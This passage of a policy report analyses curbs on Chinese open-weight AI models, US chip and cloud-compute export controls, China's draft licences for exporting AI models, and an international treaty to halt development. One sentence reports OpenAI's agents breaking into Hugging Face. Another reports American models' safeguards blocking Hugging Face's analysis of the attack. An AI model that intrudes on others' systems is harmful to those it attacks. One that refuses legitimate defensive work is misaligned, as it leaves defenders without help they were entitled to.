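A government can enforce rules like these even after a model has been downloaded, because they apply to known organisations that want its money. It can require a contractor to certify that a product contains no Chinese model, and inspect the files if it has doubts. A contractor that lied could owe three times what the lie cost the government. But enforcement is weak against distilled models, because their files may not show any link to a Chinese model. A broad rule on derivatives could also exclude American alternatives. The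 Manhattan Institute says some of this year's largest American open releases are built on Chinese models, and Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western developers also use Chinese models to generate training data.

The disclosure plan would be much cheaper to run. According to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hope this would discourage companies from using the models and avoid a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. The plan relies on companies to report honestly and to know which models they use, but a company may not know what is inside software it buys. The bill of materials would help companies find out.

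An outright ban would affect far more companies. In July 2026 the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, which Silicon Valley mostly opposed, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026). A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have made importing AI technology from China a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Large companies would probably obey such a law, and Hugging Face and American cloud companies could remove the models. But nobody could reliably find a copy on a private computer without searching it.

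The ban on Kaspersky shows why files are harder to control than services. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company from selling antivirus software in the United States or sending updates to American users. It did not punish people who kept using the software, and did not need to, because antivirus software is of little use without updates. Cutting off updates would not have the same effect on a downloaded model, which works just as well without them.

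A president might also lack the power to ban downloads without Congress. The emergency law behind most restrictions on foreign technology exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block an order against TikTok. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify.

### American open-weight models

Companies would have less reason to use Chinese models if American ones were as good and as cheap. The highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. American developers' open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Reflection released Beam in early October. It has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for each token, so it needs much less computing than its size suggests.

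The committees want the government to give American open-weight developers computing power and shared testing facilities, and to buy their models. They also want these developers to be legally allowed to train on the outputs of American frontier models. This would help them just as distillation helps Chinese developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic would be helping to train competing models. Uren, who likes the initiative, expects the two companies' lobbyists to hate this part.

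Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. Publicity alone is unlikely to make companies switch if they chose Chinese models for their low price and already run them on American servers.

The leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving this protection only to developers that release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the models' risks. Customers could plan around such a schedule, which they can't do with occasional releases. But a developer could decline if it expects to lose more from publishing than it gains from cooperation.

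The released models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, a range the institute admits is narrow. An American model no more dangerous than one already available from China would add little risk, though it would add some if it were easier to run or better at a harmful task. If Chinese developers published a very dangerous model, the United States could match it only by publishing a very dangerous model too.

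Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues for competition over restrictions and compares Chinese models to Chinese electric cars. American tariffs kept Chinese cars out, but American buyers paid more and Chinese companies took over markets abroad. CNAS (2026) argues instead that the spread of Chinese models is pushing out American open-source developers. The two arguments are partly compatible. Limiting Chinese models in government work would guarantee American developers some customers, and companies outside government work could keep using the cheaper Chinese models until a good alternative existed.

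### How a slowdown would change demand

Ben Brooks, who used to work for the open-model developer Stability AI, told the Lawfare podcast that if the United States cut off access to its open technology, China and others would fill the gap. He was speaking about export restrictions, but a domestic slowdown could also lead American customers to use foreign models.

Suppose a company can use an American model that costs 30 cents per customer enquiry and resolves 90% of them, or a Chinese one that costs 1 cent and resolves 80%. A person has to handle each remaining enquiry, which costs $5. On average, an enquiry costs 80 cents with the American model (0.30 + 0.10 × 5) and $1.01 with the Chinese one (0.01 + 0.20 × 5), so the company chooses the American model despite its much higher price. If the Chinese model improves to 85% and the American one does not improve, the Chinese model's average cost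 falls to 76 cents and the company switches. If each failure had cost only $1, the company would have preferred the Chinese model from the start.

This suggests that companies will move routine work to cheap models first and keep difficult work on American ones as long as the difference in quality is worth paying for. A halt in American development would shrink that difference gradually, as Chinese developers caught up. A six-month delay in releases would shrink it sooner, because customers would have to wait for better models that already existed. An order that shut down a model, like the one in June, could make some customers switch immediately.

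A cap on computing power for research might do the reverse. American developers would have more chips left for serving customers and could lower their prices to keep those chips in use. Amodei's waiting period would barely affect customers, since it does not stop sales.

Restrictions on use can also drive customers away. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. A government that required stricter safeguards would need to give legitimate defenders a way around them, or more defenders would switch to models like GLM-5.2.

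More American demand for Chinese weights would not necessarily speed up Chinese research. Airbnb and DoorDash pay American computing companies to run these models, and the Chinese developers receive none of that money. They would gain more if customers bought hosted access from them or had to pay under the newer licences. Either way, American developers would lose sales, which could leave them less to spend on training. People who want a slowdown might welcome that, but it would also shrink the American lead that makes a slowdown politically possible.

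## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow AI development in China by restricting the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted the computing power they can rent abroad. The controls have probably limited the size of the largest Chinese training runs. They have less effect on how many copies of a finished model people can run, and none on weights that are already public.

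### Why chips are easier to control than software

A handful of companies, led by Nvidia, design the chips that frontier developers use. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. These machines print very fine patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and each costs well over $100 million. Two South Korean companies and one American one make almost all the stacked fast memory the chips need. If any of these suppliers refuses a customer, the customer has almost no alternative. The US government has some leverage over all of them, because even the foreign ones depend on American parts, software or tools.

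Chips are also physical goods that can't be copied, and a frontier training run needs so many at once that the building and its power supply are hard to hide. Officials can count the chips that leave a factory and ask where each one went, which they can't do with a file. But a server with eight chips fits in a crate, so smugglers can still move them in small lots.

### From the first controls to the H200

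The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first controls on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters needed a licence to send China the most capable AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips. BIS extended the controls to fast memory in December 2024. That round was partly meant to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

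BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just inside the limits. The 2022 rules covered only chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections in its H800 but not the arithmetic. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the rules to cover such chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's total processing performance (TPP).

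| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Allowed from 2024, except for some months in 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Allowed case by case since December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Not allowed |

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip controls to most of the world. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes three groups of countries. Close allies could buy freely, and China and other embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double through an agreement with Washington. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries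 such as Malaysia after the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. A year later, BIS said that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, with a 25% fee for the US government. A January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and certify that American buyers had enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

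The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by May the US Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and similar AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship to China. Tencent alone had approval for 150,000. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, said in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. Beijing contributed to the delay, since Chinese customs officials were reportedly under orders in January to keep the chips out.

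### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly keeps that position. It regulates the shipment of chips to the data centre, and whether a licence is needed depends on who will rent them.

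Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the control works as follows:

1. A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States must find out who will use them.
2. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or those of its ultimate parent are in China, so a subsidiary in Singapore is covered. The same applies to companies from Macau and more than 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran.
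3. A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all the data centres that work together as one.
4. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. If the data centre won't describe its checks on customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows.
5. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence of its own if it later starts renting that much computing power to Chinese companies.

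National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell chips, to exceed the threshold. In 2025 an Indonesian company reportedly bought 32 such racks for a customer in Shanghai. Each rack has a TPP of about 2.6 million, so their combined TPP is almost seven times the threshold. A data centre with such an arrangement has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Any effect on Chinese developers will therefore mostly come after that date.

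Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer or its parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS considers these five countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips to China.

A Chinese developer can still train a fairly large model while staying below the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, 2.7 times the amount a data centre may now rent to Chinese customers without a licence. At that limit, 757 chips, the same run would take about five months. But a run six times as large, close to the biggest that Chinese developers have attempted, would take about two and a half years, and the model would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

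The rule leaves several ways around it. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It couldn't easily train one model across them, but it could run many copies of a finished model. But BIS claims that its 2023 rules already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, so the company might have to keep to half or less at each site. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

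BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos to show a user. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that an exempt system must do nothing else and can't generate text or software. Someone outside the data centre would have trouble checking this, since the same chips can do either job.

Licence applications to rent out chips get case-by-case review, while direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial. Officials could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia that it is not allowed to buy. How much the rule slows Chinese developers will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

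### Evidence that the controls slow training

The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk (2026). No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times as much as the largest Chinese models.

Chinese developers also have much less money than American ones, so the controls can't explain the whole gap. But several developers blame a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek later attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's knowledge to using less training compute than its closed rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said that serving customers took up most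 of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Such statements help companies that want the controls lifted. But the companies are also admitting to customers and investors that they are short of something they need, which is a reason to believe them.

The timing also fits, though less closely. The early controls did little to slow training because the H800 remained legal to export for most of a year, and DeepSeek was still using H800s for V3 at the end of 2024. A shortage that became serious in late 2023 would have taken another year or two to affect finished models.

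Smuggling has weakened the controls. In 2025 researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about its scale. In one case, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

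Foreign rental of computing power is even harder to add up, because much of it was legal and data centres had little reason to report it. If the November rule cuts off much of that supply, the American advantage, already about 16 to one, will grow.

Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Its best chip at the time was about four fifths as fast as an H100, so its total output would have equaled at most about 160,000 H100s, not much more than the middle estimate for smuggling. The H200s and AMD chips that Commerce approved for China would have supplied more than five times as much computing power. American licensing decisions could therefore have changed China's supply far more than Huawei could in that period.

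McGuire, the former official, projected in December 2025 that the total computing power of the chips Huawei produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's output was growing much faster. He favours strict controls. His projection depends on Chinese factories continuing to lack ASML's best machines and enough fast memory.

### Training a model and running copies

A developer needs chips both to train a model and to run it. Training ends, but running the model takes computing power for as long as it is in service, and each additional user or automated task takes more. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many people a Chinese developer can serve, how many AI agents it can run at once, and how much of its own research it can automate.

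Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed, which TPP measures. Running a model often depends more on memory speed, because a chip has to read the weights again for every token it produces. If a model has 50 billion weights of one byte each, a chip serving one user must read 50 billion bytes per token. An H20 reads 4 trillion bytes per second, so it can produce at most 80 tokens per second, while an H100, at 3.35 trillion, can produce at most 67. The H20 is slightly faster here, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then do a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

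A control based only on total processing performance (TPP) can slow a country's training of AI models while leaving it able to run them widely. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of this problem by restricting fast memory. But chips that are good at running models also help with training. A company that serves its customers with Nvidia's H20s can free its better chips for research. Reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of frontier developers' compute, also requires the model being trained to produce huge numbers of answers, and these chips are well suited to that work.

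Selling China weaker chips is a more reasonable compromise for someone who wants to delay dangerous new abilities, and so cares most about training, than for someone who fears millions of AI agents doing research or hacking. For someone with that fear, the total number of chips matters at least as much as training.

### Location checks and the bills in Congress

One way to detect smuggling is to verify a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, which is over 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

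Location checks depend on the key staying inside the chip, and they show only where the chip is. Chips in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would pass, so customers have to be checked too. Location checks may also drive buyers away. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained tracking or a way to shut it down remotely, and Nvidia denied that it did.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. Congress was about to make something similar compulsory. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

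| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill |
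| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, after talks with allies | Approved for inclusion in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce require a licence for remote use itself | Passed by the House in January |

The annual defence bill is the easiest route for such measures because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose consent the bills needed, agreed on 3 December, but neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive had added to the pressure.

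The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed since a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. Lau and colleagues describe a later draft as a permanent ban, but Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. Either version would limit the president's freedom to reverse policy as Trump did with the H200.

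The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce clearer authority over rented computing power. The November rule depends on the chips having crossed a border, but the bill would also let Commerce regulate a foreign customer's use of chips in the United States.

### The case against chip controls

Critics say the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by giving companies such as Huawei a market without Nvidia. That is probably partly true. But China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and the reported orders to keep out H200s suggest that Beijing would protect its chipmakers even if Washington let Nvidia sell freely. The objection is stronger against controls that cover chips but leave gaps for chipmaking machines. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so Chinese factories are still buying the equipment they need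 to replace Nvidia. The MATCH Act is meant to close such gaps, but negotiators softened it to let companies seek permission to service restricted machines, instead of banning that servicing outright.

A shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to use them more efficiently. ChinaTalk notes that developers short of compute often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large model is active for each token. This lets them get more out of the same chips. American developers can adopt the same methods, though, and they have more chips.

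Export controls hurt American and allied companies. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues for a defence bill that does not harm the AI chip industry. In July, Beijing called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule will immediately disrupt Israeli designers of advanced chips unless BIS has already approved them.

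Huang has long argued that the United States loses influence when Chinese developers stop writing software for American chips. Developers who have moved to Huawei's chips are unlikely to move back, and Washington could then no longer threaten to cut them off. That would weaken any attempt to trade access to chips for an agreement on AI. But keeping that influence means selling China chips that help it train stronger models. Moolenaar, who welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), thinks China should not be able to buy the best chips.

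### Why the controls cannot recall published weights

Chip controls restrict the hardware available to train a model, but once its weights are public, most of the people who run it are outside the controls. An American or European company can buy as many chips as it can afford and run a Chinese model on them. Even in China, running one copy takes very little hardware. The smallest version of GLM-5.3 needs 217 gigabytes of memory. Two H200s have 282 gigabytes, which is below the 758 at which the November rule starts.

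For open-weight models, the controls therefore mainly affect when the weights are published. If each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds about 3.25 months to the American lead, halving Chinese compute would delay Chinese models by about three months, or by half that if distillation made up half the difference. Such a delay would have moved the release of GLM-5.3's weights from late August 2026 to between mid-October and early December. Defenders would have had those extra weeks to repair their software before anyone could download the weights.

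## China's draft export licences for AI models

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to control exports of advanced AI models. Chinese developers would need a licence to send the weights of a model above certain thresholds abroad. Beijing could then decide whether foreigners can download the next generation of Chinese models. The proposal does not limit what developers train or use inside China.

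### Prohibited and restricted technologies

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001 and revises it every few years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 edition. The centre explains that the catalogue separates prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, from restricted ones, which a company can export with a licence.

The new proposal, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), is usually called Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The ministries would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the main ones. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough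 to attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data. The restricted group includes AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities and the core technology of large models.

These controls are still a draft, but one duty took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export has already begun. It must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Registration applies in four cases:

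- The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology in China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity.
- MOFCOM tells the company to register.

Registration lets officials see who is exporting what, though it is not a request for permission. ChinaTalk found no such interim duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It connects the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Beijing had the sale reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, Beijing could stop a similar sale through export law, so a developer could not escape the controls by moving its headquarters.

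It is less clear whether a developer must register before publishing weights for anyone to download, since publication has no single recipient and no price. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

### The three thresholds for large models

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model met any of three conditions. Core technology means the weights, important intermediate versions, the source code, the design, and the methods for training the model and running it faster.

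| Threshold | Chinese models that had reached it by 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP | None |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| A place in the global top ten | Depends on the ranking |

The first two rows are based on Epoch AI's estimates. The compute threshold is the one the United States used in the abandoned Diffusion Rule. Parameters here are essentially weights, so the second threshold is a limit on a model's size.

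Chinese developers are more likely to reach the size threshold because they often use the mixture-of-experts design, which produces very large models. Judging by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights, of which 95 billion are active for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The most compute any Chinese developer is thought to have used would be enough for about 35 trillion tokens.

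A developer can stay below the two-trillion-parameter threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, and might lose little performance if it used the same number of active parameters and the same training data. This becomes harder as developers plan larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), and it would have to abandon that plan to stay below the threshold.

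The top-ten condition is the broadest and the hardest to predict. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, its training efficiency or how heavily people use it worldwide, so a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. The ministries do not name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. A model that nobody outside the company has tested has no public ranking, so its developer may not know whether it needs a licence until after the release.

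GLM-5.3 is below both numerical thresholds. It might still have counted as a top-ten model for its skill at finding vulnerabilities, since it matched Mythos 5 in Z.AI's own tests of that skill. A successor could also fall under the entry for vulnerability-finding tools, which would require a licence, or the one for malicious code, which would ban its export. For anyone worried about hacking, which of these two entries applies matters more than the size threshold.

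### Whether "important data" is a separate condition

Press accounts disagree about how training on "important data" would affect whether a model is controlled. China's cyberspace regulator defines such data broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the controls would apply to models that were trained on such data and also either have two trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post, treats the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for control.

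If both conditions had to be met, a developer could export a model of any size as long as it had trained the model only on ordinary web text.

The annex to the announcement supports the second reading. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, it controls training on important data separately, with its own exceptions. A model is exempt from this control if the important data were lawfully public. It is also exempt if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used, did not substantially improve core research ability in their field, and cannot be reproduced in the model's answers, provided the developer took the necessary security measures. The firm adds that these exceptions do not exempt a model from the controls on core technology. A two-trillion-parameter model trained entirely on public text would therefore still need a licence, and a small model trained on important data might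 need one too.

### What the exceptions leave open

MOFCOM said in official answers, republished in full by IT之家, that its export controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Hosted access does not transfer any, so the ministry would not control it, whereas Lutnick's June order treated access to Fable as an export.

| What the developer does with a covered model | Proposed treatment |
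|---|---|
| Has already published the weights | No control |
| Serves foreigners through an app, a website or their own software | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on a phone or computer | No control |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Releases it as open source | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |

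Kimi K3 is an example of the first row. It has more than two trillion parameters, but its weights are already public, so anyone may keep downloading them. Moonshot AI would need a licence to export the training code, which is not public. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

An unpublished model is not in the public domain, so its first release would depend on the automatic licence. MOFCOM says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the developer reports them. If so, the licence would change little. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the process would mean in practice. Officials would also learn about each release in advance from the developer's filing, and could ask the developer to wait.

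The ministry has not defined open source in its answers either. Officials who took a strict view could decide that a model with private training data, or with licence conditions like GLM-5.3's, is not open source and needs an ordinary export licence.

Foreign cloud companies have a related problem. Z.AI offers models through Amazon Web Services, so a copy runs on Amazon's computers. The automatic licence for deployment abroad is meant for cases with controllable risk, such as a developer's own cloud, and Amazon's cloud may not qualify. Colville thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships for the most capable open-weight models. But once a developer has published the weights, Amazon can download them, so the problem mainly concerns models that a cloud company receives before their weights are public.

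### After the consultation

The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Akin's article, posted on 20 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describe the changes as proposed. This is weak evidence about what the ministries did with the comments, because both articles seem to have been written before the deadline. The duty to register continues until a final catalogue takes effect.

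It is also unclear whether any developer has changed its release plans because of the draft. Developers had some warning. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the ministry was already consulting AI and chip companies about export controls in July. According to 張's *中美角力｜憂技術外洩 內地擬收緊外國訪問國產AI模型權限*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering a stricter review before release, after which they could ask a developer to postpone publication or limit foreign access. Such a review could hold back weights even if the export licence remained automatic.

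### Beijing's motives

MOFCOM gives safety as its main reason for the AI controls. It says it wants to keep tools for writing malicious code away from criminals and hostile groups, and to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing. The ban on exporting malicious-code systems fits this explanation. So does leaving hosted access unrestricted, since a developer can refuse dangerous requests on its own servers. But a government concerned mostly with misuse would be unlikely to promise near-instant licences for open-source releases, which let anyone remove a model's safeguards. Safety also doesn't explain why unusually efficient training should make a model need a licence.

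The controls on training methods, source code and chip designs look more like protection of intellectual property. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal these, and a competitor would value them highly. ChinaTalk points out that Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security in 2020, and so does not separate the two aims.

Others see the draft licences as a bargaining tool. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 argues that Washington has long restricted chips and equipment, and that Beijing can now respond by restricting Chinese technologies that others need. China set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. This gave Beijing a say in any sale. MOFCOM also promises easier exports among members of the World AI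 Cooperation Organization, which could let Beijing use access to Chinese technology as a reward for good relations.

The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it is aimed at any country. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that a country that used to import technology and now also exports it has to keep its list up to date. That explanation is partly reasonable, since the last revision was only in July 2025, but routine revisions don't usually come with an immediate duty to register. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that this was "more than routine maintenance".

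The desire to protect know-how and gain leverage explains more of the draft than safety does. It explains why the draft covers solar panels as well as AI, and why officials want a record of exports before they settle the rules. Safety is probably a real motive for the entries on hacking, but it has not led Beijing to give up the advantages of open release.

### What it means for a slowdown elsewhere

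The draft makes it less certain that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best weights, but it does not show that they will stop. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Developers would also have a new reason to offer a strong model only as a hosted service, because hosted access would need no licence and earns them money.

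If Beijing held weights back, an American restriction on a dangerous ability would stay effective for longer. If Chinese officials had delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by another six months, the four-month gap that CAISI measured in hacking ability would have been about ten months for anyone wanting to download such a model. Defenders would have had six more months to repair their software, provided that Z.AI's safeguards on the hosted version held and no other developer published an equally capable model.

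The US government could not count on China's export licences to block open-weight releases. Chinese officials would decide each case for their own reasons, and might approve a release because US restrictions on American companies had left customers looking for an alternative.

Even a strict export limit would do little to slow Chinese research. A developer in Hangzhou exports nothing when it trains a model, uses it to help build the next one or sells it to customers in China. It would also keep its chips, staff and data. The controls would affect when foreigners receive a Chinese model, but not how soon China catches up with the United States.

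The licences could indirectly slow Chinese developers somewhat. These developers learn from each other's published models and cannot publish weights openly to Chinese users alone, so if fewer models came out, weaker Chinese companies would have less to build on. Training abroad could also become harder, because a company that rents chips in Malaysia has to send its code and intermediate versions of the model there. MOFCOM's list of cases that qualify for automatic licences includes data centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, but does not mention rented ones. A developer using a rented data centre might then need a Chinese licence to send its code there, and the data centre might need a US licence for the chips.

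## Proposals for an international halt and how it would be checked

China's export licences would not slow Chinese research, and American law has little power over it. To stop development in both countries, their governments would need an agreement, and each would want to check that the other was keeping it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted such a treaty in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and they fear human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to control it. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

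Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership.

### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. The agreement would set limits on training based on compute, and a technical body under the council would organise inspections and propose changes to the limits.

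| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
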